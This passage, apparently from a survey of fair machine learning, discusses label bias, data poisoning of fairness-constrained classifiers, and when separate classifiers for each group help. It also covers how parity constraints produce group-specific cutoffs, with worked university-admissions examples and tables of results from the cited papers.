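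A further theorem covers restricted classes of classifiers, provided that the best classifier in the class is fair and remains the best after small distortions of the probabilities. All these results assume that the rule to be recovered satisfies the constraint on the true data.

Sharma and colleagues turned this assumption into a definition in their 2025 paper. They call a distribution ideal if the best group-aware rule satisfies a given fairness constraint exactly, whatever the costs of the different errors. For a single feature with a normal distribution among the positives and among the negatives of each group, a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity exactly when three conditions hold:

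- The groups have equal base rates.
- The distance between the average positive and the average negative, measured in standard deviations, is the same in both groups.
- The ratio between the spread of the positives and the spread of the negatives is the same in both groups.

Suppose half of each group graduates, and test scores have a standard deviation of 10 among both graduates and non-graduates in each group. Graduates average 70 in A and 60 in B, and non-graduates average 60 and 50. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule accepts scores above 65 in A and 55 in B. It accepts 69% of future graduates and 31% of future non-graduates in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds at once. If B's graduates averaged only 55, the test would predict less well in B, and the best rule would accept 60% of its future graduates. An ideal distribution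 therefore requires the groups to be equally predictable as well as equally successful.

When the data are not ideal, Sharma and colleagues look for the nearest ideal distribution and shift the data towards it. They measure nearness by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one distribution differs from another. One version, which they call affirmative action, changes only the disadvantaged group's data. They also apply the method to the internal representations of language models, for example to reduce bias in guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

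Label bias also affects whether fairness and accuracy conflict. In 2019, Wick and co-authors showed that a fair model can be more accurate than an unfair one on unbiased data, and argued against assuming that the available data are the right test. In 2020, Dutta and co-authors searched for the nearest distribution on which the two groups are equally easy to classify. They measured ease of classification with Chernoff information, which reflects how well the best possible rule can tell positives from negatives. Sharma and colleagues object that equal Chernoff information does not guarantee equal true positive rates or equal acceptance rates.

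Such results show that a conflict found in biased data may disappear in the true distribution, but not that it always will. The nearest ideal distribution may not be the true one. If the university's true base rates are 60% and 50%, adjusting its data to equal base rates would erase a real difference by assuming WAE.

### When someone chooses the errors

Blum and Stangl assume that errors are random among B's positives. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) considers the worst case, in which an adversary replaces a small share α of the training data with anything they like. Without a fairness constraint, accuracy falls roughly in proportion to α. With one, it can fall much further, because a few false records can make a fair rule look unfair to a small group. If α is 1%, the adversary can shift the apparent acceptance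 rate by up to 17 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of the population, but by only about one point for a group that makes up 95%.

Earlier work by Konstantinov and Lampert had found that under demographic parity or equal opportunity, the loss could stay large however small α was. Blum and colleagues reduce it by letting the classifier sometimes ignore its own prediction and decide at random. The worst-case loss then depends on the constraint:

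| Constraint | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Calibration | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds, predictive parity | Large even when α is small |

For α = 1%, √α is 10%, so equal opportunity can be far more fragile than demographic parity. The opposite is true when positives are missing at random. Equal opportunity tolerates a lot of random loss because it compares shares of positives, but a small group has even fewer positives, which an adversary can exploit by corrupting them.

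### Bias within a group

Random errors leave the order of applicants within a group unchanged. In the university example, multiplying every probability in B by 0.8 preserves the ranking within B, so a lower cutoff can undo the bias. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, argue that much of the field assumes, without saying so, that bias preserves the order within each group. Researchers often choose a fairness measure and then, among equally fair models, prefer the one that performs best on the data. Favier and Calders prove that several common versions of this reasoning require bias to be monotonic within each group, meaning that it never reverses the order of two members.

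They illustrate the favourable case with an invented example about who will obtain a PhD, in which bias discourages religious people from applying:

| Languages spoken | Not religious, fair and recorded | Religious, fair | Religious, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 2% |

A 2% cutoff on the recorded probabilities accepts non-religious people who speak two languages but rejects religious people who do, even though the religious people have a higher fair probability. Setting the cutoff on recorded probabilities at 2% for the non-religious and 1% for the religious selects exactly the people whose fair probability is at least 2%.

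Bias can also change how applicants rank within a group. Favier and Calders imagine software that favours men when it screens job applications. It may prefer a man whose CV says "he" to one who writes "I", because it recognises the first as a man more easily. In the university example, suppose the records miss 40% of part-time graduates in B, who often take longer than six years, but no full-time ones. A part-time applicant with a true probability of graduating of 0.7 then has a recorded probability of 0.42. This is below that of a full-time applicant whose true and recorded probabilities are both 0.45, so no cutoff for B can accept the part-time applicant and reject the full-time one.

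Favier and Calders conclude that if bias is monotonic, meaning it preserves the order of people within each group, finding the best model amounts to finding the best cutoffs, and many elaborate fairness methods are unnecessary. If bias isn't monotonic, a model shouldn't aim to match the data within each group. They cite experiments by Goethals and co-authors in which many fairness methods reordered people within groups for no apparent reason. A method that reorders people this way contradicts its own assumption if it also measures success by accuracy on the recorded data.

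### Modelling the bias directly

An institution that knows something about how the errors arose can build that knowledge into training instead of imposing a constraint. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) does this with a programming language for rules that hold with a stated probability. A neural network estimates the probability that the true label is positive, and a rule converts this into the probability that the recorded label is positive. If the network's estimate for an applicant from B is 0.75, and under the rule one in five truly positive applicants gets a negative label, the predicted probability of a positive record is 0.6. Training adjusts the network so that these predictions better fit the actual records. Afterwards the university would remove the rule and use the network's estimate of the true label.

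The method does not require the groups to be equal. In simulations where the groups really differed, it removed the part of the gap due to label bias and kept the real difference, while the methods that enforced equal acceptance rates removed both. Small errors in the assumed rate of label bias also had little effect on accuracy. When the true rate was 30%, accuracy was highest at an assumed rate of 30% and changed little at nearby rates.

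The researchers tested their method on data from 856 students, using errors made by real people. They knew whether each student had passed an exam, and they had guesses from annotators who had been primed in an earlier study to be biased against male students. They trained on the guesses and tested on the exam results. Their method predicted the results better than other methods for reducing bias, but not as well as a model trained on the exam results. When they tested on the guesses instead, the other methods wrongly appeared better.

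Adriaensen and colleagues needed both kinds of label to make the comparison, and they also used them to estimate the bias. They did not try to learn the size of the bias and the classifier together from biased records alone, because different combinations of the two can fit such records equally well. A small sample with trustworthy labels can be enough to estimate the bias rates.

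## When does a separate classifier predict better, and does every group gain?

An institution that trusts its labels, or has corrected them, still has to decide whether to fit one model for everyone or a separate model for each group. Suppose applicants with a grade average of 3.0 have a 60% chance of graduating if they are in group A and a 40% chance if they are in group B, perhaps because B's schools grade more leniently. If equally many applicants in each group have that average, a group-blind model will estimate 50% for all of them. This is too low for A and too high for B, and more data won't help because the model can't distinguish the two groups.

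Separate models can help only if the same features predict different outcomes in the two groups. Different base rates alone are not enough. If a given grade average meant the same chance of graduating in both groups, but group A had more applicants with high grades, A would have the higher graduation rate, and a single model could still give every applicant the right probability.

### The benefit of splitting

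Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, measure how much accuracy a group-blind model gives up. For each group s, let y_s(x) be the true probability of a positive outcome for someone with features x. The loss L_s(h) of a model h is the average distance between its prediction h(x) and y_s(x) in that group. They judge a model, or a set of models, by the group with the larger loss, and define the benefit of splitting as

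benefit = min_h max_s L_s(h) − max_s min_h L_s(h)

The first term is the worse-off group's loss under the best group-blind model, and the second is the worse-off group's loss when each group has its own best model. The benefit is never negative, because the institution could always give both groups the same group-blind model. This assumes that the institution knows the true probabilities and can use any function as a model.

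For an extreme case, suppose the university's only feature is whether an applicant took a year out before applying, and half of each group did:

| Probability of graduating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Took a year out | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Did not | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A group-blind model can predict 0.5 for everyone, which is always 0.4 away from the true probability. No group-blind model does better. It must give people with the same feature the same prediction, and the distances from that prediction to 0.9 and 0.1 add up to at least 0.8, so at least one group has an average loss of 0.4 or more. Separate models can predict the exact probabilities, so their loss is 0 and the benefit of splitting is 0.4.

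Even with a loss of 0, the university would make some mistakes, because outcomes remain uncertain. With a cutoff of 0.5, the separate models would misjudge 10% of each group, while any group-blind rule would have error rates that average 50% across the two groups.

The benefit shrinks if the feature itself reveals the applicant's group. These are the losses when the probabilities stay the same but the groups differ in how many people took a year out:

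| Took a year out in A | Took a year out in B | Loss of the best group-blind model, in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, a prediction of 0.9 for everyone is correct for both groups. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that splitting brings no benefit if the groups have the same link between features and outcomes, or if their features never overlap. They also prove that the benefit is greatest when the features are similar and the links are different. A group-blind model that performs as well as separate ones may therefore be inferring people's group from their other features.

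Judging models by the worse-off group instead of by average loss also affects how much splitting appears to help. Suppose B makes up only 10% of the applicants in the original case. The group-blind model with the lowest average loss follows the pattern in A, so its loss is 0 in A and 0.8 in B, an average of 0.08. Splitting would spare B from predictions that are almost always badly wrong, but it would lower the average loss by at most 0.08.

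The benefit of separate classifiers can also depend on the kind of model the institution uses. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one group's values on a feature cluster around 20, and its members above 20 are positive. The other group's values cluster around 80, and its members below 80 are positive. A group-blind rule with a single cutoff misclassifies about half of one group. But a rule that classifies everyone between 20 and 80 as positive is almost perfect for both, so a more flexible group-blind model removes the need for separate classifiers.

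### Limited data

In practice, the university has to estimate the probabilities, and a separate model for B learns only from B's records. If B is small, the model may fit accidents in those records and predict new applicants worse than a pooled model, trained on everyone, would. Wang and colleagues give bounds on the gain from splitting in this situation. With high probability:

- The gain is at most the share of people about whom the two separate models disagree, plus a margin for sampling error.
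- The gain is at least half of that share, minus the distance between the groups' feature distributions, minus three times the average training error, minus the same margin.

If the share of disagreement differs between the two groups, the first bound uses the smaller share and the second uses the larger. The margin grows with the model's complexity and shrinks as the smaller group gets larger. It is wide enough to limit the bounds' practical use. For a linear model with nine features, 8,000 people in each group and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 0.67, so the second bound cannot guarantee any gain.

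Wang and colleagues also compared separate and group-blind models on 40 public datasets, treating the first yes-or-no feature in each as the group. Splitting helped little when the two separate models mostly agreed. It helped a lot in two datasets where the groups had similar features but clearly different models. When both the features and the models differed, the gain was always noticeable with logistic regression but sometimes small with decision trees. This fits the idea that a flexible group-blind model can adapt to each group. The experiments provide little evidence about small groups because every group had at least 8,000 people.

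Later results with images are mixed. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that separate classifiers did well on datasets with balanced groups but did not beat the pooled model on one set of skin images, whether the groups were defined by sex or by age. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) reports that models for specific skin tones ranked images more accurately in all three groups than a model trained on a balanced mixture.

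### Adding a group term to a single model

Many models use group membership in a more limited way than separate classifiers do. They add or subtract a fixed amount for belonging to a group, but give every other feature the same weight in both groups. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, call this a coupled classifier. In a linear model, the options are:

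| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Group-blind | w · x |
| Coupled | w · x + a fixed amount for the group |
| Separate | w_A · x in A, w_B · x in B |

Adjusting predictions by a fixed amount is enough if the same grades go with a somewhat lower chance of graduating throughout group B, but not for the year out, which raises the chance of graduating in one group and lowers it in the other.

Dwork and colleagues use a similar case to show how much accuracy a coupled model can lose. Suppose everyone in A who took a year out graduates and nobody else in A does, while the reverse is true in B. No linear rule with a group term gets all four combinations of group and feature right. If the combinations are equally common, the rule misjudges at least a quarter of the applicants, whereas separate linear rules make no mistakes. Dwork and colleagues prove the same lower bound of 1/4 on the worst-case loss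 for linear regression, measured by squared error, and for decision trees of limited size. A tree can branch on group, but a small one may not have room for both groups' patterns. These are worst cases, and the loss on ordinary data may be much smaller.

### Decoupled training

Separate training leaves open how the groups' results should compare with each other. The method of Dwork and colleagues deals with this in two steps. For each group, a learning algorithm first produces a range of classifiers that accept different numbers of people. The method then chooses one classifier per group so that the combination has the lowest joint loss, a formula in which the institution states how it weighs accuracy against fairness. For demographic parity, one such formula is

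joint loss = λ × error rate + (1 − λ) × Σ |acceptance rate of group − average acceptance rate|

where the sum runs over the groups and λ is between 0 and 1.

In the running example of 200 applicants, the single cutoff has an error rate of 0.30 and acceptance rates of 70% and 30%, so the sum is 0.4. The most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity has an error rate of 0.34 and a sum of 0. If λ is 0.95, the joint loss is 0.305 for the single cutoff and 0.323 for the parity rule, so the university should keep the single cutoff. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 0.35 and 0.17, so it should choose the parity rule. The two losses are equal when λ is about 0.91.

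The method finds the best combination efficiently if the joint loss is monotonic, meaning that it never rises when a classifier becomes more accurate while accepting the same number of people from each group. The algorithm then needs only the most accurate classifier for each number of acceptances. The formula above is monotonic, but some that penalise unequal error rates are not. Consider

(1 − λ) × (error in A + error in B) + λ × |error in A − error in B|

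With λ = 0.75 and error rates of 10% and 30%, the joint loss is 0.25. If the institution deliberately raised A's error rate to 30%, the loss would fall to 0.15, although nobody in B would be better off. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who misteaches the stronger students to close a gap in performance. The formula avoids this problem only if λ is at most 1/2.

To help small groups, the method also uses data from other groups. When it trains the model for B, it counts each record from B fully and each record from A with a weight θ between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores A and 1 pools the data. In theory, the best weight is 0 once a group is large enough, and how large depends on how differently the same classifiers perform in the two groups. The researchers chose θ in their experiments by testing different values on data held back from training.

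The experiments used 45 of 47 public datasets, again with an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as the group. Decoupled linear regression with data borrowed from other groups beat the alternatives on many datasets and did worse on far fewer. Without borrowed data, the coupled model was significantly better than separate models on a number of datasets. Much of the success therefore depended on sharing data across groups.

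Related work on hate speech also suggests that group information helps only with enough training data. Annotators from different demographic groups may label the same message differently. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) found that knowing an annotator's demographics improved predictions more when the same combination of characteristics had appeared in training. The relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.16 when the labels included an "unclear" category and 0.08 when they did not. The paper recommends using demographic information selectively.

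### Would each group choose its own model?

A set of separate models can be more accurate on average and still be worse for one group. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose that an institution should treat groups differently only if each group benefits. With R_g(h) for the error rate of model h on new people from group g, h₀ for the pooled model and h_g for the group's own model, they require two preference guarantees:

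- Rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀), so no group would do better under the pooled model.
- Envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′), so no group would do better under another group's model.

In one of their examples, two groups, A and B, have opposite patterns, and A has slightly more data. Separate models have an error rate of 33% in each group. The pooled model fits A's pattern, so its error rate is 33% in A and 67% in B. Requiring equal accuracy from a single model would give both groups an error rate of 50%, which helps B but makes A worse off than it needs to be. Separate models satisfy both guarantees and, in this case, also give equal accuracy.

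Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, apply the same two conditions to any model that uses group membership, and call them fair use. They connect these conditions with consent: if people could withhold their group or report a different one, no group would have a reason to do so under a model that satisfies fair use, because the model's average accuracy for that group would not improve.

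Both guarantees concern group averages, so some members of a group may still get worse predictions. They also assume that people want accurate predictions. Patients plausibly do, but most university applicants want to be admitted, and a group might prefer a less accurate model that admits more of its members. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails in such cases. Ustun and colleagues consider parity the appropriate standard for hiring and sentencing.

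Separate models that directly minimise the number of errors always satisfy the guarantees on training data, because each is the best available model for its own group's records. Whether the guarantees also hold for new people depends on group size. According to a theorem by Ustun and colleagues, the number of people needed per group grows with the inverse square of the smallest advantage found in training, so halving that advantage quadruples the number needed.

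Their algorithm therefore doesn't automatically give every group its own model. It splits the population by one attribute at a time, such as sex and then age, and discards any arrangement that violates a guarantee in a statistical test on held-out data. They compared it with separate logistic regressions for every group:

| Dataset | Groups | Violations with separate logistic regressions | Violations with the algorithm | Models the algorithm used |
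|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Violent rearrest | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The violations are those that were statistically significant on test data. Careful splitting alone does not explain the algorithm's success, because the algorithm also trained its models by directly minimising errors. The same splitting procedure with ordinary logistic regression produced violations on four of the five datasets. Avoiding violations could also mean smaller gains. On the rearrest data, the algorithm's largest gain for any group was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the separate logistic regressions.

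The algorithm requires data on people's demographic groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that forms groups without this data and trains a classifier for each, so that each group prefers its own. The paper reports that the method was more accurate and fairer than methods that had access to sensitive attributes.

### How often models fail the test

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested fair use on six medical datasets. With the usual approach, a logistic regression with a term for each group attribute, at least one group had a statistically significant fair use violation for error rates on four of the datasets. The same was true on five datasets for how well the model ranked patients, and on five for calibration.

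One reason is that a model may be too simple to represent combinations of attributes. In an invented example of theirs, the only information is age and sex:

| Group | Actual outcomes | Errors without group attributes | Errors with group attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 negative | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 positive | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 positive | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 27 negative | 0 | 0 |
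| All | | 50 | 24 |

The model with group attributes has one term for being young and one for being female. Since both raise the score, it wrongly predicts a positive outcome for all the young women. Using group membership halves the errors overall, but all the remaining errors are for young women. A group can also lose out because developers usually choose between models by overall accuracy, which can favour a model that helps one group at another's expense.

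Training a separate model for each combination of age and sex would solve the problem in the table but would leave less data for each model. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that separate models eliminated all the violations on one medical dataset but increased errors for a group of HIV-positive patients on another. No method avoided violations in every case. They suggest giving each group whichever model works best for it, whether pooled, coupled or separate. If the pooled model works as well as the others for a group, the institution doesn't need to ask that group's members for the information.

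Results for language models are similarly uneven. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested whether adding a demographic profile to a prompt helps a model predict a group's judgements, such as whether a text is offensive. In models without instruction training, the profile increased agreement with the group's most common answer by 3.2 percentage points on average, and 10 of the 11 models improved. However, predictions improved for some groups and got worse for others.

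### When nobody can tell whether every group gains

Checking whether a small group gains is difficult even when there are few groups. Suppose that two models give different decisions for 10% of a group's members. An analyst needs about 4,000 people from that group to distinguish a one-point difference in accuracy from chance at two standard errors. With 400 people, the difference would have to be at least about three points.

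The difficulty grows quickly as a model uses more attributes. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) defines the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain in accuracy that any group receives over a model that ignores group attributes. In its example, which uses an income dataset and eight groups defined by sex, race and immigration status, adding group attributes reduced the overall error rate on held-out data from 19.5% to 19.3% but raised the error rate in six of the eight groups. The largest increase was 2.8 percentage points. The other five were 1.2 points or less, and some may be due to chance.

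They then ask how well any statistical test can distinguish a model that harms at least one group from one that gives every group a gain of at least ε. Suppose there are d groups, with m people in each. In the worst case, the test's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least

1 − (1/√d) × (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2)

This bound makes sense only for the sum of the two rates, although the paper presents it as a bound on their average. The bound can approach 1, but a test that always gives the same answer has an average of 1/2.

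Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves the number of people in each. With data on 8 billion people, roughly the population of the world, and a required gain of one percentage point, the bound changes abruptly:

| Attributes | Groups | People per group | Minimum sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 262,144 | 30,517 | 13% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 15,258 | 97% |

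With 19 attributes, no test can be relied on to do much better than guessing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set the limit on attributes at the point where the lower bound on the sum of the test's two error rates reaches 50%. By that standard, a dataset of 50,000 people allows at most three attributes. Four would split it into 16 groups of 3,125 people, and the two error rates would add up to at least 53%.

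These limits apply when the analyst makes no assumptions about the data. Harm to a single unknown group among thousands is especially hard to find, but the problem may be easier with real data. In experiments based on the income data, estimates of the benefit were more accurate than the worst-case theory predicts. An analyst could also assume that similar groups respond similarly, but would then have to defend that assumption. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) extends the approach to numerical predictions and to the quality of a model's explanations, and shows that the test's reliability depends on the task.

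When the data cannot settle whether a group benefits from its own model, the conclusion depends on the default assumption. Ustun and colleagues assume that each group benefits unless there is significant evidence of harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that it does not unless there is evidence of a gain. A small group could easily pass the first test and fail the second with the same model.

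### Gains in predicting a biased label

These studies measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a separate model can appear to help a group while making its predictions worse. Suppose that applicants with a certain grade average have a 60% chance of graduating in either group, but the records again miss one in five graduates from B. The recorded chance is then 60% in A and 48% in B. If the groups have equally many such applicants, the pooled model estimates 54% and accepts them all. B's own model estimates 48% and rejects everyone from B:

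| Decision about B's applicants | Correct according to the records | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model accepts them | 48% | 60% |
| B's own model rejects them | 52% | 40% |

According to the records, B gains four percentage points from having its own model, but in reality it loses 20. A's model would also accept these applicants, so B's model passes the tests of both rationality and envy-freeness. More data of the same kind would only make the apparent gain more certain.

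The separate model is still easier to correct if the university learns how many graduates the records miss. Dividing by 0.8 restores the separate model's estimate for B to 60%. Dividing the pooled estimate by 0.8 gives 67.5%, which is wrong for both groups, because the pooled model mixed A's accurate records with B's biased ones.

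## Why do parity constraints lead to different thresholds for different groups?

Separate models give each group its own estimates, but an institution can still apply one cutoff to all of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a single cutoff minimizes the total loss from mistakes if a mistake causes the same loss in either group. But equal acceptance rates or equal false positive rates usually require a higher cutoff for one group than for the other. Menon and Williamson derived optimal rules for demographic parity and equal opportunity in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017).

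### Deriving the two cutoffs

The university's single cutoff of 0.5 accepts 70 applicants from A and 30 from B. Suppose it still has 100 places but must accept 50 applicants from each group. Within each group, it does best to accept those most likely to graduate. From A, it accepts the 40 applicants at 0.8 and 10 of the 30 at 0.6. From B, it accepts the 30 applicants at 0.6 or above and 20 of the 30 at 0.4. The cutoffs are therefore 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with a lottery among applicants at each cutoff.

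Compared with the single cutoff, 20 applicants from A with a probability of 0.6 lose their places to 20 from B with a probability of 0.4. Each of these 40 changed decisions lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, so the total falls from 140 to 132 out of 200.

The general formula comes from putting a price on the gap. Let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of all applicants. Accepting someone with probability η is worth an amount proportional to η − c, where c is the cutoff that the costs of the two errors imply. Now let the university charge itself λ/π_A for every acceptance from A and credit itself λ/π_B for every acceptance from B. The group's share appears because one acceptance changes the rate of a small group more than that of a large one. Counting the charge or credit, an acceptance is worthwhile if

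η > c + λ/π_A in group A

η > c − λ/π_B in group B

The university then chooses λ so that the two acceptance rates match. Whenever the rates match, the charges and credits cancel out, so a rule's net value equals its actual value. No rule has a higher net value than this one, because it accepts exactly the people whose net value is positive. So no other rule with equal acceptance rates has a higher actual value.

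In the running example, each group's share is 0.5 and λ is 0.05, so one group's cutoff rises by 0.1 and the other's falls by 0.1. If the unconstrained rule already accepts both groups at the same rate, λ is zero and neither cutoff moves, as *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) points out.

### The same rule in terms of rank

Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, show that the best rule under demographic parity accepts the same top share of each group. To find that share, the university can rank each group from most to least likely to graduate and average the two probabilities at each position, weighted by group size. It should accept the positions where the average is above 0.5:

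| Position within the group | Probability in A | Probability in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Next 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Next 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Next 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Next 10% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Next 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Last 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The university can accept from 40% to 60% of each group and expect 132 correct decisions out of 200. Gaucher and her co-authors also give an exact formula for the loss. The applicants' own probabilities are on average 0.20 away from 0.5, and the averaged ones are 0.16 away. Multiplying the difference of 0.04 by 200 gives the eight correct decisions lost.

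The sizes of the groups affect which group's decisions change. If A made up 80% of the applicants, the position with probabilities of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B would average 0.52, and the university would accept 70% of each group. It would treat A as before, but in B it would accept everyone at 0.4 or above and a quarter of those at 0.2. The formula gives the same answer with λ = 0.06, which puts the cutoffs at 0.575 for A and 0.2 for B.

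The derivation gives no reason to want equal rates. It would work just as well for applicants born in odd and even months, and would show how to equalise those two groups with the smallest loss. Gaucher and colleagues state that they "do not argue for or against the policy itself". Someone who accepts demographic parity can use the result to set thresholds, while someone who rejects it can cite the eight lost decisions as an objection. Corbett-Davies and colleagues stress the loss, which they found could be large in data from Broward County. That loss is measured against recorded outcomes, so it may be partly or wholly illusory if the labels are biased.

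### How equal opportunity changes the form

Under equal opportunity, only future graduates count towards a group's rate. Accepting an applicant whose probability of graduating, η, is 0.8 therefore raises the expected true positive rate twice as much as accepting one whose probability is 0.4, so the penalty is proportional to η. In group A, an acceptance is worthwhile if η − c − λη/g_A is positive, where g_A is the share of all applicants who belong to A and will graduate. Solving for η gives a cutoff that is a multiple of c, rather than c plus an adjustment. For equal false positive rates, the penalty is proportional to 1 − η, and g_A is replaced by n_A, the share of all applicants who belong to A and won't graduate.

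| Constraint | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | c + λ/π_A | c − λ/π_B |
| Equal opportunity | c / (1 − λ/g_A) | c / (1 + λ/g_B) |
| Equal false positive rates | (c + λ/n_A) / (1 + λ/n_A) | (c − λ/n_B) / (1 − λ/n_B) |

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives all three forms from one theorem, using a classical result about the most powerful statistical tests.

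At the university, g_A is 0.3 and g_B is 0.2. With λ at 0.05, equal opportunity also puts the cutoffs at 0.6 and 0.4, but requires different numbers of acceptances at those cutoffs. One of the best rules is the university's earlier rule for equalized odds, under which it accepts 40 applicants from A and about 33 from B, and the expected number of correct decisions is 133.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity give the same cutoffs here because the example is symmetrical and c is 0.5. If c were 0.1, the same λ would give cutoffs of 0.2 and 0 under demographic parity but 0.12 and 0.08 under equal opportunity.

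### Using group membership only in training

Many institutions can't or won't use group membership when they decide about a person. Some researchers have therefore designed algorithms that use each person's group during training to make outcomes nearly equal across groups, but produce a model that doesn't take group as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods disparate learning processes. They try to reduce impact disparity (unequal outcomes) without treatment disparity (the use of group membership in the rule).

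Lipton and his co-authors prove that a group-blind rule can't be more accurate than openly using different cutoffs. Whatever share of each group the blind rule accepts, separate cutoffs can accept the same shares while choosing the candidates in each group who are most likely to succeed. The blind rule must therefore either make the same decisions or replace some of those candidates with others less likely to succeed. The theorem covers limits on the difference or the ratio between acceptance rates. It still applies if the institution promises not to reject anyone in the disadvantaged group whom the unconstrained rule would have accepted.

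If other features fully reveal a person's group, a flexible enough algorithm can infer the group and still apply different cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues think such a model deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses group directly. If the features reveal group only partly, the algorithm has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 job candidates, half of them women. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and men had 11 years on average while women had five. Women also had longer hair, which had no effect on hiring. The researchers trained an existing algorithm of this type to equalise hiring rates, and it nearly did so, but by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old practice, while some long-haired men got jobs for which they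 had too little experience. With separate experience cutoffs for women and men, the employer would have hired the most experienced candidates from each group.

### What the real data showed

The researchers then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's positive labels to negative. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance.

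The algorithm changed 43 test decisions from admit to reject. Five of these applicants were women, all with features more typical of the men. Many of the applicants who gained a place were men with features more typical of the women. The algorithm raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, its maximum. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy. Their main advantage was that they could reach almost 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

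The same comparison on five public datasets gave larger differences. These figures are the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, with the separate cutoffs set to match the accuracy of the blind algorithm:

| Dataset | No constraint | Blind algorithm | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
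| Employees leaving | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On the income and credit data, the blind algorithm made the disparity slightly worse. On the credit data it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%, so separate cutoffs could give up a lot of accuracy to reduce the disparity and still match it. Lipton and colleagues attribute some of these failures to approximations in the algorithm they tested. The experiments therefore overstate the losses caused by blindness itself, and a better algorithm could come closer to the theoretical limit.

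### The best rule that cannot see the group

Later work identified that limit. For demographic parity, Gaucher and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues show that the best group-blind rule replaces each person's group with the probability of belonging to it. An applicant with features x should get in if

η(x) > c + λ × [P(A | x)/π_A − P(B | x)/π_B]

The cutoff now varies from person to person. With groups of equal size and λ at 0.05, an applicant whose features suggest a 90% chance of belonging to A faces a cutoff of 0.58, and one with a 90% chance of belonging to B faces 0.42. An applicant from B whose features are typical of A also faces 0.58, and so is treated like the short-haired women in the simulation. Even the best possible blind rule is unfair to such applicants, so the unfairness is not a defect of one algorithm.

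With two groups, Gaucher and colleagues can convert the blind problem, where the institution doesn't see each person's group, exactly into one where it does. The conversion treats each person as a member of whichever group their features are more common in. Nobody had found an equivalent conversion for three or more groups when Gaucher and colleagues wrote.

Blindness can be very expensive. Suppose the university knows only each applicant's probability of graduating. Compared with rejecting everyone, accepting all 50 applicants at 0.8 adds 30 expected correct decisions. But 40 of them belong to A and 10 to B, so it also opens a gap of 30 percentage points. The same is true at every level:

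| Probability | Change in correct decisions if the university accepts everyone at this level | Change in the gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +30 | +30 points |
| 0.6 | +10 | +10 points |
| 0.4 | −10 | −10 points |
| 0.2 | −30 | −30 points |

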